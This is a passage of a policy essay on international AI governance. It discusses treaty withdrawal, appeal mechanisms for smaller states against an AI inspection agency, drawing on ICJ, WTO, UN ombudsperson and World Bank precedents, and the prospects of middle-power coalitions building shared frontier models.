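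In 2009 the Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving. It also encouraged exporters to insist on a right to take back nuclear equipment if the buyer withdrew. Both ideas would suit an AI treaty, because a country should not be able to collect chips for ten years as a member in good standing and then leave and use them to train whatever it likes.

### Whether anyone could leave an AI treaty

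The case for forbidding exit is that a departing country could soon do great harm. A thousand H100 chips running at about 40 percent of their rated speed could train a model up to Scher and colleagues' limit in roughly a month, and would have cost about $31 million at 2025 prices. Three months' notice would give other countries little time to respond. If such a model could endanger everyone, a right to leave would be a right to put other countries at risk, and no republican would count that as a liberty a people should have.

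Yet a treaty that nobody could leave, run by a council that few could influence, would come close to what republican theorists call domination. A ban on leaving would also, in practice, bind only the smaller members. The United States used exit clauses to leave its treaty with Russia on missile defences in 2002 and its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and nobody could have stopped it even if the treaties had lacked those clauses.

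It would be better to separate the limits on training from membership in the agency. A country could leave the agency on a year's notice, giving up its vote, its payments and its access to shared models, but it would still be bound by the ban on the most dangerous training. Chips that it bought as a member would stay under inspection. The agency could not impose new duties on it, so a country that left because a few governments had captured the council would at least escape their later decisions. But a fixed training limit becomes less safe as methods improve, so someone would have to update it for former members too. That should be a technical panel that the council does not appoint.

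The great powers need a different withdrawal rule. If the United States or China withdrew, all the founders should lose their special powers over the other members, who accepted those powers in exchange for restraints on the two leaders. Smaller states could also have a collective right to leave. One small state's withdrawal would put little pressure on the council, but if a third of the members could suspend the founders' privileges by jointly declaring that the council had broken the treaty, the council would have a reason to listen to them before they did so.

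### When a signature would carry weight

Consent comes in degrees, and a treaty can be worth having even if consent to it is weak. A ban that prevented a catastrophe would not become wrong because Bolivia signed it reluctantly. But its defenders would have to justify it by the danger it addressed, and they could not use Bolivia's signature to excuse giving stronger states privileges that the danger did not require.

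For its signature to do more to make the treaty legitimate, Bolivia would need a tolerable alternative to signing. A country that kept to the common limits without joining should keep ordinary trade and the chips it already had, and lose only the extra benefits of membership. Bolivia would also need to take part in the negotiations before the text was final, with its own advisers and enough time to consult them. The legal scholar Samantha Besson requires consent to be free, fair and informed, and a government that cannot tell what a technical annex does has not given informed consent.

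Bolivia's people should also have a part in the decision. A vote in an elected parliament, held after the full text is published, would be better evidence of their agreement than a minister's signature at a summit. Parliament should vote again whenever the agency asks for a new kind of power, and every few years on whether to remain. If parliament votes to leave, the agency should keep Bolivia's hospitals connected during the notice period, because parliament is not free to vote to leave if it expects hospitals to lose their systems the next morning.

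## How a smaller state could challenge a decision

Few disputes with an AI agency would be serious enough to make a state leave it. A government that inspectors have wrongly accused would usually rather stay and clear its name, so it needs a way to challenge the decision.

### Editors and authors

Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, distinguishes two ways in which people control a government. They act as its author by electing representatives who compete to find policies that serve everyone, which makes the government less likely to overlook a good policy. They act as its editor by challenging decisions before an impartial judge, which makes policies that serve only a faction less likely to survive. The comparison is to a newspaper editor, who writes few of the articles but can send any of them back. Pettit (2024) still lists contestation as one of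 three broad kinds of popular control.

For a small state, the right to appeal a decision may be worth more than an equal vote. One vote among 190 rarely decides anything, and a large majority that wanted to close Paraguay's only big data centre could do so under almost any voting rule. On appeal, a judge would ask whether the closure was justified, however many governments supported it. Officials who expect an appeal also tend to drop weak cases, so the right has an effect even when nobody uses it.

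Judges can only review decisions that an agency has made. Ghana could appeal if Forethought's project took away its good standing, but no judge could make the members offer it cheaper models or a larger share of the profits. The right to challenge decisions can therefore protect a state from an agency's actions, but it is only a partial substitute for votes because it does little to help the state win benefits the agency never offered.

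Pettit names three conditions for effective challenges. Everyone must accept roughly the same considerations as relevant, the institution must work in the open, and all sides must trust whoever hears the complaint. He thinks any international body can meet these conditions if no country or group of countries dominates it, because governments can insist on them when they set the body up, and because governments are fewer and more persuasive than citizens facing a state. This is too optimistic for AI, because most of the proposed bodies would start with one or two dominant members. Smaller states would have to secure a right to an independent appeal before they signed, while the founders still wanted their signatures.

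Buchanan and Keohane make challenge central to a wider question, which is when a global institution has the right to rule. Besides the continuing consent of democracies, they look for three things:

- The institution does not persist in violating basic human rights.
- It provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better.
- Its conduct matches its own procedures and stated goals.

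An institution can meet each of these to varying degrees. They cite research showing that the International Monetary Fund fell short on the last in the 1990s, when it enforced its loan conditions less strictly on countries with rich and powerful patrons. An AI agency that excused its leading members' allies from its rules would have the same fault.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this because officials know their institution better. Buchanan and Keohane therefore want institutions to publish reasons for their important decisions and give outsiders, such as campaign groups and national parliaments, the information to test them. If an institution refuses, people may infer that it is hiding a problem. Outsiders should also be able to challenge the standards themselves. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. Similarly, a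 court might confirm that inspectors had applied a computing threshold correctly without considering whether the threshold made sense.

Publicity would help least where an AI agency relied on spies or on details that could help someone build a dangerous model. A small state would then need a formal procedure, which could fail it at any of five points:

1. Standing: can it bring the complaint at all?
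2. Evidence: can it see and answer the case against it?
3. Independence: is the judge free of the accuser and the agency?
4. Time: will a remedy come before the damage is permanent?
5. Compliance: will a powerful state obey if it loses?

### Getting a case heard

The United States exploded 67 nuclear devices in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In April 2014 the islands' government filed cases at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, accusing all nine nuclear-armed countries of failing to negotiate disarmament. The Court can decide a case between states only if both accept its authority. Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted it in advance, but the other six had not, and the cases against them went no further.

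The Court dismissed the remaining three cases in October 2016 without considering whether anyone had broken the law. According to Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*, the judges divided nine to seven on India and Pakistan and eight to eight on Britain, where the president's casting vote decided the case. The International Court of Justice's *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016) explains that Britain and the Marshall Islands had no "dispute" when the case began, because Britain could not have known that the islands were accusing it of breaking the law. The islands' foreign minister had urged all nuclear powers to do more. A delegate later told a conference in Mexico that those powers were "failing to fulfil their legal obligations", but Britain was not at the conference and the delegate did not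 mention it by name. The Court also refused to infer a dispute from the two countries' votes at the UN or from Britain's opposition to the lawsuit.

It is reasonable to require that a state hear a complaint before it is sued. But the two governments clearly disagreed by the time of the judgment, and the case had taken almost two and a half years to reach this preliminary point after the application of 24 April 2014 (International Court of Justice, *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016*, 2016). A formal letter to London beforehand would probably have satisfied the Court. Sending one now would not help, because in February 2017 Britain stopped accepting the Court's authority over claims about nuclear disarmament unless the other four recognised nuclear powers also take part.

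An AI treaty could avoid both problems. Members would accept its court's jurisdiction when they joined and could not add exceptions later. A written complaint that went unanswered for thirty days would count as a dispute.

The UN General Assembly can get around the need for consent by asking the Court for an advisory opinion on a legal question. In June 2017 Mauritius persuaded it to ask about the Chagos Islands, which Britain had separated from Mauritius before independence. The vote was 94 to 15, with 65 abstentions. In February 2019 the Court advised, by 13 votes to 1, that Britain should end its administration as rapidly as possible. Britain disregarded the opinion at first, but it opened talks in 2022 and signed a treaty in May 2025 to hand over the islands and lease back the military base for 99 years.

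Vanuatu, with about 330,000 people, led a similar campaign on climate change. In July 2025 the Court unanimously advised that states have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that those that breach it may owe compensation. In 1996 the Court also said that the nuclear powers must negotiate disarmament and bring the talks to a conclusion, but they have not done so.

Smaller states could ask the Court for an advisory opinion on whether a government must stop AI companies on its territory from harming other countries. The opinion would not be binding and would come too late to stop a particular model. But no great power could veto the request, and courts and negotiators would cite the opinion for years.

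### Secret evidence and the case of Yassin Kadi

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda. Every country had to freeze his money. The committee gave him no evidence and no hearing, and he could get off the list only if a government took up his case.

Kadi sued in the European Union's courts because an EU regulation had frozen his European assets. In September 2008 the EU's highest court ruled that the EU had to respect his right to be heard even when carrying out a Security Council decision. It annulled the freeze but gave the EU three months to correct its procedure. The European Commission sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons and listed him again. He won a second judgment in 2010 and the final appeal in 2013. By then the UN had removed him from its own list, eleven years after adding him.

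The first judgment alarmed the Council because its sanctions would have had little force in Europe if courts kept annulling them. In December 2009 it created an ombudsperson who collects information from governments, questions the listed person and reports to the committee. Since 2011, if the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off the list after sixty days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the Council. In the first decade, roughly seven in ten petitions succeeded, and the committee never overruled a recommendation for removal.

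This is a big change for a body that had offered no hearing at all, but it has limits. The ombudsperson deals only with the list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State, and sees secret intelligence only if the government that holds it agrees. A Swiss judge who held the post resigned in 2021, criticising its lack of institutional independence. No similar office hears complaints from states. The reform also depended on a court whose rulings could unfreeze bank accounts in 27 countries, and a judgment from Paraguay's courts would have put much less pressure on the Council.

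### A court that one member can close

For its first two decades, the WTO had the most effective appeals system of any international body. Any member could bring a case against any other. A panel heard both sides, seven appeal judges reviewed points of law, and a ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it.

A small country could win a case at the World Trade Organization and still not get the other side to comply. Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, challenged American restrictions on online gambling and won in 2005, but the United States did not lift them. In 2007 arbitrators let Antigua retaliate by disregarding up to $21 million a year of American copyrights and patents, which it has hesitated to do. The European Union did much better over illegal American steel duties, which President Bush withdrew in December 2003, within weeks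 of its threat to put tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods. Bangladesh is the only one of the least developed countries that has ever brought a case.

WTO appeals ended in December 2019, when too few judges remained to hear them because the United States had blocked new appointments. Pan (2025), in *Breaking the Impasse of Appointing Members of the WTO Appellate Body*, explains that a panel's ruling has no effect while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can now appeal to a body with no judges and ignore the ruling indefinitely. Thirty-one cases were stuck this way in December 2024. The United States argued that the judges had exceeded their powers, and Pan agrees that reform is overdue. But blocking appointments deprived every WTO member of a working appeal, including those not involved in the disagreement.

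Fifty-four WTO members, half of them EU countries, had by then agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States had not. Pan suggests that a majority of all members could appoint fewer than seven new judges, to show that they were rescuing the appeals system and not making a habit of outvoting other members. Pan concedes that the United States might respond by blocking the judges' budget and boycotting their hearings. An AI treaty could prevent the problem more easily by keeping judges in office until their successors arrive and making a panel's ruling final if nobody can hear an appeal within ninety days.

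### Complaints from people

Only governments can use most of these procedures, and they may not care about the people an agency has harmed. The World Bank's Inspection Panel, which began work in 1994, takes complaints from any two or more people who say that a Bank project has hurt them because the Bank broke its own rules. Its three members can read the Bank's files and question its staff, and they can never work for the Bank afterwards.

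After the first complaint to the World Bank's Inspection Panel, about a dam in Nepal, the Bank dropped the project. The Panel received about 130 complaints in its first twenty-five years and fully investigated roughly a quarter of them. The Panel can only report its findings, and the Bank's board decides what to do. In 2000, after a critical report on a plan to resettle 58,000 farmers in the Chinese province of Qinghai, China withdrew its request for a $40 million loan and paid for the project itself, so the report did not protect the people who already lived there.

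A similar panel at an AI agency could hear complaints from a hospital that had lost its systems, or from people whose government would never complain for them. Gädeke defends such people's claim against outside powers.

| Procedure | Standing | Evidence | Independence | Time | Compliance by the strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Court, case between states | Only if both accept the Court | No power to force a state to hand over documents | High | Years, though interim orders take days or weeks | Poor when vital interests are involved |
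| World Court, advisory opinion | Needs a vote in the General Assembly | Any UN member may submit a statement | High | About two years | Not binding, slow political effect |
| UN ombudsperson | People and groups on one list | Whatever governments agree to share | Fair | About a year | Good since 2011 |
| WTO before December 2019 | Any member | Both sides see the case | High | Two or three years | Good, weaker for tiny winners |
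| WTO since December 2019 | Any member | Both sides see the case | High at the first stage | No limit if the loser appeals | Optional |
| World Bank Inspection Panel | Two or more affected people | Full access to Bank files | Fairly high | One or two years | Borrowers can do without the loan |

### Closing a data centre in Paraguay

Paraguay's dams produce cheap electricity, which attracts data centres. Suppose the United States tells an AI agency that one of these data centres is secretly training a model above the agreed limit. The centre has 2,000 advanced chips, 200 of which run hospital records and the tax system. The agency orders Paraguay to close it.

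Paraguay would normally be entitled to notice, but a week's warning would give the operator time to finish the training or copy the model elsewhere. The inspectors therefore can't give advance notice, though they can still hand over a written order on arrival that states which rule the centre allegedly broke, when it did so, and where Paraguay can appeal.

Secrecy causes more trouble at the next step, because Washington may have an informant inside the company and refuse to reveal its source. Since 1997, British courts have handled secret evidence by using special advocates. These security-cleared lawyers see the evidence and argue for the accused, but may not discuss it with the accused. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that the accused must also learn enough about the case to give the advocate useful instructions. Paraguay could use such a lawyer, but the United States would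 have to grant security clearance to anyone who read its files.

It would be better to treat the intelligence as a tip about where to look. Once inside, inspectors can read the chips' logs, compare electricity use with the declared work and search for partly trained models. Paraguay can examine all of this evidence for itself. After a few days the inspectors should know more about the centre than any foreign intelligence service, and if they have found nothing, the centre should not stay closed because of secret intelligence.

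A hearing could follow within a week, by video, before three judges drawn by lot from a standing list that excluded both countries' nationals. As an interim measure, they could seal 1,800 chips and leave the hospitals and tax office running on the rest, rather than close the whole data centre or leave it fully open. They would then have sixty days to issue a final ruling with published reasons, and the order would lapse if they missed the deadline. Without a deadline, the agency could win by delay, since customers would move elsewhere long before Paraguay won.

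If the accusation proves false, the agency should compensate Paraguay for its actual losses from a fund that all members pay into, and recover the money from the United States if American officials had held back evidence of Paraguay's innocence. Existing systems compensate poorly for wrongful decisions. The WTO normally awards nothing for past losses. In 2014 an EU court awarded an Iranian company €50,000 for more than three years wrongly spent on a sanctions list, although the company had asked for more than €7 million.

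### Acting first and reviewing afterwards

The main objection to such appeals is that they would slow the agency down when speed matters most. In *Dispersing Power within the State*, Pettit rejects a general version of this objection, that dividing power creates so many veto points that government cannot function. An appeal heard after the agency acts is not a veto point, because the agency needs nobody's permission to act. Similarly, under American surveillance law, the attorney general may authorise a wiretap at once in an emergency but must apply to a court within seven days. If the court refuses, the wiretap ends and the government can rarely use what it heard. The weakness of that system is that the judges usually hear only the government's side.

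Some arithmetic shows why the agency should be able to act on thin evidence but not rely on it for long. Suppose closing the centre costs Paraguay $1 million a day if the accusation is false, and leaving it open does $1 billion of harm if the accusation is true. Let *p* be the probability that the accusation is true. Closing the centre for *n* days is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents, 1,000 × *p*, is greater than the expected cost of a mistake, *n* × (1 − *p*), both in millions of dollars.

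| Length of closure | Accusation must be at least this likely |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.7% |
| 14 days | 1.4% |
| 60 days | 5.7% |
| 365 days | 26.7% |

The required standard of proof should rise with each extension of a closure, because a weak tip can justify closing for a week but a year's closure needs much better evidence. If the possible harm were $100 billion, a year's closure would be worthwhile even at a probability of 0.4 percent, so people who think AI could cause a catastrophe will want long closures on slight suspicion. But inspectors are already on site, and a few more days of inspection would usually be a better response to doubt than another year of closure.

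Acting on weak evidence also means making many mistakes. If the agency orders a two-week closure whenever an accusation is 5 percent likely to be true, then out of every twenty closures, nineteen will hit innocent countries, costing them $266 million in total, and one will prevent $1 billion of harm. The rest of the world could compensate all nineteen countries and still be far better off, but if it doesn't, a few small countries will bear the cost of keeping everyone safe.

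The agency should also publish how often each accuser turns out to be right. Judges could then give less weight to tips from a government that had usually been wrong, and governments would have a reason to check their tips before submitting them.

### The United States as the accused

Suppose instead that an engineer at a Californian company reveals that the company is training a model above the limit, and Paraguay files a complaint. Paraguay has no data centre at stake, so the treaty would have to let any member complain about a breach that endangers everyone.

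The evidence a smaller state would need to challenge a decision is now on American soil. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a good rule for getting access to evidence in another country. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the governing council vote within twelve hours to stop it. But no country has ever made such a demand, and the American law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security.

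A smaller state can quickly win an interim order from an impartial court and still fail to change what a powerful state does. On 3 April 1998, Paraguay sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over Ángel Breard, a Paraguayan whom Virginia had sentenced to death without telling him of his right to contact his consulate. Within six days, the Court unanimously asked the United States to delay the execution. Virginia executed him on 14 April.

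Final rulings have been little more effective. In 1986 the Court found that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua and owed it compensation. The United States had already stopped taking part in the case, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991, after a change of government, and the Court never awarded it anything.

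An award is harder to withhold if the money has been deposited in advance. When the United States and Iran settled their hostage crisis in 1981, they set up a tribunal for financial claims and put $1 billion of Iran's frozen assets into an account to pay Americans who won claims. Iran had to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. American claimants have since received more than $2 billion. The United States, the stronger party, did not have to fund an account of its own. An AI treaty could require the leading AI powers to make the largest deposits, in banks outside their control, and let trustees pay whatever the judges awarded. Deposits would compensate smaller states more reliably than they would protect them, because a rich country might decide that a forbidden model was worth the money.

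### Recourse without a court

Other members may still be able to put pressure on a great power that judges cannot force to obey. One small state's protest is easy to ignore, so a treaty could let any fifteen members force the council to reconsider a decision and answer their objections in writing. About a dozen governments, including those of Switzerland, Costa Rica and Liechtenstein, worked together to get the UN Security Council's sanctions ombudsperson created and strengthened. The Kadi judgment gave them a strong argument, and they had a reform ready that the Security Council could accept.

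Expiry dates, or sunset clauses, help states that have few allies. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990 with no end date. By the late 1990s France and Russia wanted to ease them, but the United States and Britain could veto any resolution that did so, a power the legal scholar David Caron called a "reverse veto". Most of the sanctions lasted until 2003. When the Council banned arms sales to Ethiopia and Eritrea in May 2000, it set a twelve-month limit, and the ban ended on schedule.

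Legislators can turn renewal into a routine, however. When the US Congress expanded surveillance powers after the attacks of September 2001, it set sixteen provisions to expire, but in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. An AI agency's order against a particular country should therefore lapse after six months unless the council, including a majority of the members outside the founding group, votes to renew it on fresh evidence. General limits on dangerous models should stay in force, but their thresholds should be reviewed on a fixed date each year. Decades of inconclusive reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggest that a fixed date achieves little by itself, so the AI treaty should also oblige the council to adopt or publicly rebut its scientists' recommendations.

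Those scientists need to be independent. Pettit favours giving some decisions to bodies that politicians don't control, as many countries do with interest rates and electoral boundaries, because politicians would be tempted to make those decisions for their own benefit. He also cites an argument that international regulators are harder for one company to capture because they deal with so many companies. That argument is weaker for AI, because an agency would deal mainly with a few very large companies and might hire most of its experts from them.

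Governments can also remove an inconvenient official. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, headed the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, and its members unanimously re-elected him in 2000. In 2002 the United States accused him of mismanagement and called for his dismissal. He was then trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons convention, which would have opened the country to the organisation's inspectors. The members dismissed him that April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but by then he had lost the job and the United States had invaded Iraq. A treaty creating an AI agency should allow only a court to remove the chief inspector, and only for proven misconduct, and should keep the inspector in office until the court rules.

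## Coalitions of middle powers

Fair votes, expiry dates and independent judges all need the great powers' agreement, and a small state negotiating alone has little to offer in return. Some researchers and politicians therefore want smaller states to build power together before negotiating. They mostly mean middle powers such as Japan, South Korea, Canada, India and Germany, which host no leading AI developer but have enough wealth, talent or industry to bargain as a group.

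### A frontier model of their own

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious proposal, which is for "bridge powers" to train frontier models together. Bridge powers are countries with good researchers, data and computing power, but too little of each to keep up with the frontier alone. The memo gives no fixed list of members. It has twenty-nine authors, and its lead drafter works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

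Abecassis and colleagues argue that a country relying on American or Chinese AI lets the supplier copy its data, worsen its terms of trade or withhold the best models, while a country that avoids foreign AI may fall behind economically and militarily. They think open models help for now, but expect security agencies to push for blocking the release of these models once they become dangerous enough.

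The cost projections extend past growth rates, 2.4-fold a year for training runs and 1.9-fold for hardware.

| Projected cost | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| One leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

A leading laboratory may need several training runs and clusters a year, and the memo cautions that the figures are unreliable. At the same growth rates, a training run in 2030 would cost about $38 billion and a cluster about $74 billion, so countries that could afford to enter the race might not be able to stay in it. Other estimates are much higher. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, estimates that a joint project by allied democracies would cost about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed's summary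 of an interview with him. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

The coalition would start with very little computing power. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China had 231,000, and the other G7 countries together had 79,000. The Blueprint counted on five European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. But the European Commission opened the tender only on 30 July 2026, and Brookings reports that the first sites should start operating around mid-2028. The gigafactories would also depend heavily on chips from American companies, so the US government could delay the project by refusing export licences.

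The Blueprint finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The figure includes people who left those countries long ago and settled in California. Good pay and a public mission might bring some of them home, but the figure counts potential recruits and doesn't predict how many would join.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that the coalition need not match American spending. The Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came fairly close to the frontier for less money, and even a project that fell short would leave behind engineers, data and infrastructure. This is a persuasive case for building a good model somewhat behind the best, but a much weaker case that the coalition could stay at the frontier.

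### Cheaper strategies

Brookings recommends "modular sovereignty", in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would share the most expensive work, such as large training runs and testing, while each country kept control of its own applications. They would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where buyers care more about who controls a system than about its price. Canada, India, Britain, Australia and the Nordic countries could join later.

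Part of the evidence is that these countries already develop AI models. Japan's Noetra project, which builds models for robots and factories, has investment from 44 companies and organisations. South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 in the United States and 35 in China. The argument is strongest on public purchasing. EU public bodies spend about €2 trillion a year, and firm orders from them would let companies borrow to build. Most of that spending is unrelated to AI, but one percent of it would be €20 billion a year, twice the public money on offer for the gigafactories.

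Brookings compares two European precedents. Airbus had a company responsible for delivering aircraft and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X, a plan for shared European cloud computing, had a standards association and little capital, and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. Even a well-run coalition would face serious obstacles. China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. The whole effort would also need several hundred billion dollars, while governments can plausibly find tens of billions.

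Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil (2026) argue in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that the best strategy depends on how AI develops. Their Carnegie analysis defines four scenarios, based on how fast the frontier moves and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap alternatives: "Chokepoint World", "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. The United States then has the means and the motive to keep the best systems from foreigners, as it briefly did in June 2026.

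These two variables also raise a problem for the Blueprint. A joint frontier model would be most valuable when the gap is large and growing quickly, but that is also when the coalition would be least able to build one. If the gap is small, a country can use a cheap open model and has little need of a joint project.

Carnegie's main advice is to become hard to replace somewhere in the AI supply chain, which would help in almost every scenario and most of all in the worst ones. It also advises governments to gather information and keep their options open where the right choice is unclear. Its examples are Taiwan's investment in chips in the early 1980s and China's in electric vehicles in the 2010s. Both succeeded enormously, but two famous successes are little evidence of how often such investments fail.

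Other analysts think middle powers should rely on using AI instead of building it. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball 2026) argues that they can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Forethought suggests hosting data centres in return for guaranteed access, investing in AI companies, and using so much AI that cutting a country off would hurt the supplier. The last suggestion could backfire, because heavy use would also increase the country's own losses from a cut-off, and the company might have no choice about cutting it off, as Anthropic had none in June.

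### What a coalition lets its members refuse

A coalition helps its members mainly by improving their fallback position. The country in the earlier example values American AI at 100 and its own efforts at 20. With no other supplier, it would accept American demands that left it up to 80 worse off, whether through money, trade concessions or a military base. Now suppose it joins a coalition, pays 10 towards a shared model, and can use that model if it refuses the American terms.

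| | No coalition | Good shared model | Poor shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the fallback | 20 | 70 | 25 |
| Most the United States can demand | 80 | 30 | 75 |
| What the country keeps after that demand and its share of the cost | 20 | 60 | 15 |

The good model protects the country even if the country never uses it and keeps using American AI. But the model has to be worth more than 30, or the country would have been better off saving its money.

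However, a shared model worth 70 would add nothing if the country could still switch to Chinese AI worth 80. The coalition is therefore most useful as insurance against the two great powers acting together, and for countries such as Japan that would not trust a Chinese supplier with their defences or power grid.

A coalition can also weaken a treaty by refusing to join. The great powers could go ahead with an AI treaty if Uruguay alone rejected it, but if the EU, Japan and South Korea rejected it together, the treaty would lose the main suppliers of advanced chip machinery and memory.

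| Source of leverage | Who has most of it | Why it matters | Its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | EU, Japan, India | AI companies need customers to pay for their data centres | A boycott also hurts the coalition's own users |
| Chip machinery, materials and memory | Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea | Nobody can replace them quickly | American export law reaches some of the machinery |
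| Energy | Canada, Norway, Gulf states | Data centres need cheap, reliable power | Developers can often build elsewhere |
| Talent | Spread across many countries | Leading laboratories recruit worldwide | Governments cannot order researchers home |
| Regulation | EU | Large companies have changed their behaviour to stay in its market | A company can keep new models out of that market |

A coalition with its own frontier laboratory could also offer to stop training in exchange for a say in the rules. But the laboratory would add another developer to the race, which would make the world more dangerous if the talks failed.

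The two think tanks disagree about using this leverage. Carnegie wants middle powers to find positions they can use to secure access. Brookings says they should not use their place in the supply chain to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation, but that mutual dependence is a reason for restraint. Japan's experience supports Brookings. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips. South Korea developed other sources, and Japanese suppliers lost business. A government can probably use a chokepoint only once or twice before its customers find alternatives, so keeping the option is worth more than using it.

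### How a great power could split it

There are only a few highly valuable suppliers, and most of them rely on American protection. Suppose a threat to withhold chip machinery works only if five countries all keep to it, and each independently does so with probability 0.8. The threat would then hold with probability 0.8⁵, or about one in three. The United States would need to sway only one member to break the coalition. It could offer the Netherlands guaranteed access to the best models, or put pressure on South Korea by pointing to the American troops stationed there.

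The United States already leads a rival group, Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains. It has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, which joined in June 2026 after France initially objected. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter's immediate target was China's WAICO, but Brookings points out that its wording could also cover a project among middle powers. The draft may never have been sent. China could put similar pressure on members of such a project that buy its cheap models or sell it much of what they produce.

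A coalition can give its members a reason to stay. Under the Brookings plan, members would have access to shared computing power and to each other's public contracts only while they kept contributing. That would not help a member under economic attack, so the coalition would also need a fund to compensate any country sanctioned for keeping a joint promise. Since 2023, the EU has had a law that lets it respond jointly when an outside power uses trade to coerce a member. Japan and South Korea have no equivalent arrangement with Europe.

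### The case that it will not work

Gideon Rachman doubts the whole project. Five days after the Shenzhen summit, he argued in The Straits Times that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will only compound their problems. If he is right, then during the years the coalition needs to build data centres and models, its members will have to rely on the powers they want to depend on less.

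An essay by the political scientist Ian Bremmer on interest.co.nz observes that most middle powers also still depend on the United States for weapons and for coordinating their forces, as well as for AI. Even with a perfect shared AI model, Japan could not ignore a threat to withdraw American troops. Bremmer thinks the United States and China could undermine anything new that others tried to build, so he recommends that middle powers put their money and diplomacy into existing bodies such as the UN and the WTO.

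Drawing on history, the Indian politician Manish Tewari similarly describes middle powers as structurally dependent on an order they criticise but cannot shape (*Middle Powers In The Fourth Industrial Era*, 2026). An earlier, more liberal order gave them some part in setting norms in exchange for military and diplomatic support. On this account, the great powers granted them much of their influence, and it shrank when the great powers lost interest.

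Middle powers also disagree with one another. Dye (2026), in *The Chances for a “Middle Powers” Strategic Alignment Don’t Look Good*, argues that they lack the shared ideology to sustain a global movement. India and Germany may both dislike American control of AI and still want different policies on surveillance, trade and Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Middle Powers Club Would Make the World More Dangerous* opposes forming such a coalition at all. It appeared while Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was seeking trade deals in India, Australia and Japan.

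Middle-power coalitions have a better record than the sceptics imply, but mostly on subjects where the great powers had less at stake. *The return of great power relations* (Raby, 2026) credits middle-power diplomacy with contributing to international rules on landmines, small arms and chemical weapons. The landmine ban changed what many other countries did even though the United States, China and Russia never joined. A ban on dangerous AI without those three would achieve far less. More recently, the Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* collects agreements that middle powers made with one another to bypass the great powers, so they can cooperate without sharing an ideology.

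Rachman's point about dependence is a strong objection to any plan to confront or overtake Washington. It is a weaker objection to getting a decent substitute, because a country that is already dependent has the most to gain from a better fallback. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) takes roughly this position. It favors small partnerships built on complementary strengths over AI independence, which it treats as out of reach for middle powers. Such partnerships would need less agreement than a worldwide movement but would leave more countries out.

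### A third club

A successful coalition would be one more powerful group that Ghana did not belong to. CSDS (2026), a research centre in Brussels, describes the best-known middle powers after the Cold War as "white, western, wealthy, democratic, usually stable". The present candidates are more varied, but almost none are poor. Okolo and Raji count two of them, Canada and Britain, among the few countries that already hold most of the resources for AI, so to Ghana they look much like the frontier powers from which they seek protection.

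The plans contain little about countries like Ghana. The Blueprint expects its partnership to strengthen members relative to "frontier states and non-participating countries", and promises their industries "privileged" access to the models. It suggests that licensing rights could grow with each member's contribution, and Brookings likewise proposes access in return for contributions. That is a fair way to divide costs among Germany, Japan and South Korea, but a country with no money or chips to contribute would get nothing from it.

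The coalition could even make the poorest states worse off. Richer countries already attract many of these states' best engineers with higher salaries, as Okolo and Raji describe, and a coalition project that offered good pay and important work would recruit in Lagos as well as London. If the coalition withheld chip machinery during a dispute with Washington, chips would become more expensive for everyone, including countries outside the dispute.

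Still, a third supplier would help Ghana if it sold on reasonable terms. Ghana could use the coalition's offer to resist American or Chinese demands, much as the coalition's own members would. It would lose that benefit if the coalition agreed with Washington on whom to cut off. As now designed, the partnership would be a third club, but if it competed with the other two, it could reduce their power over outsiders.

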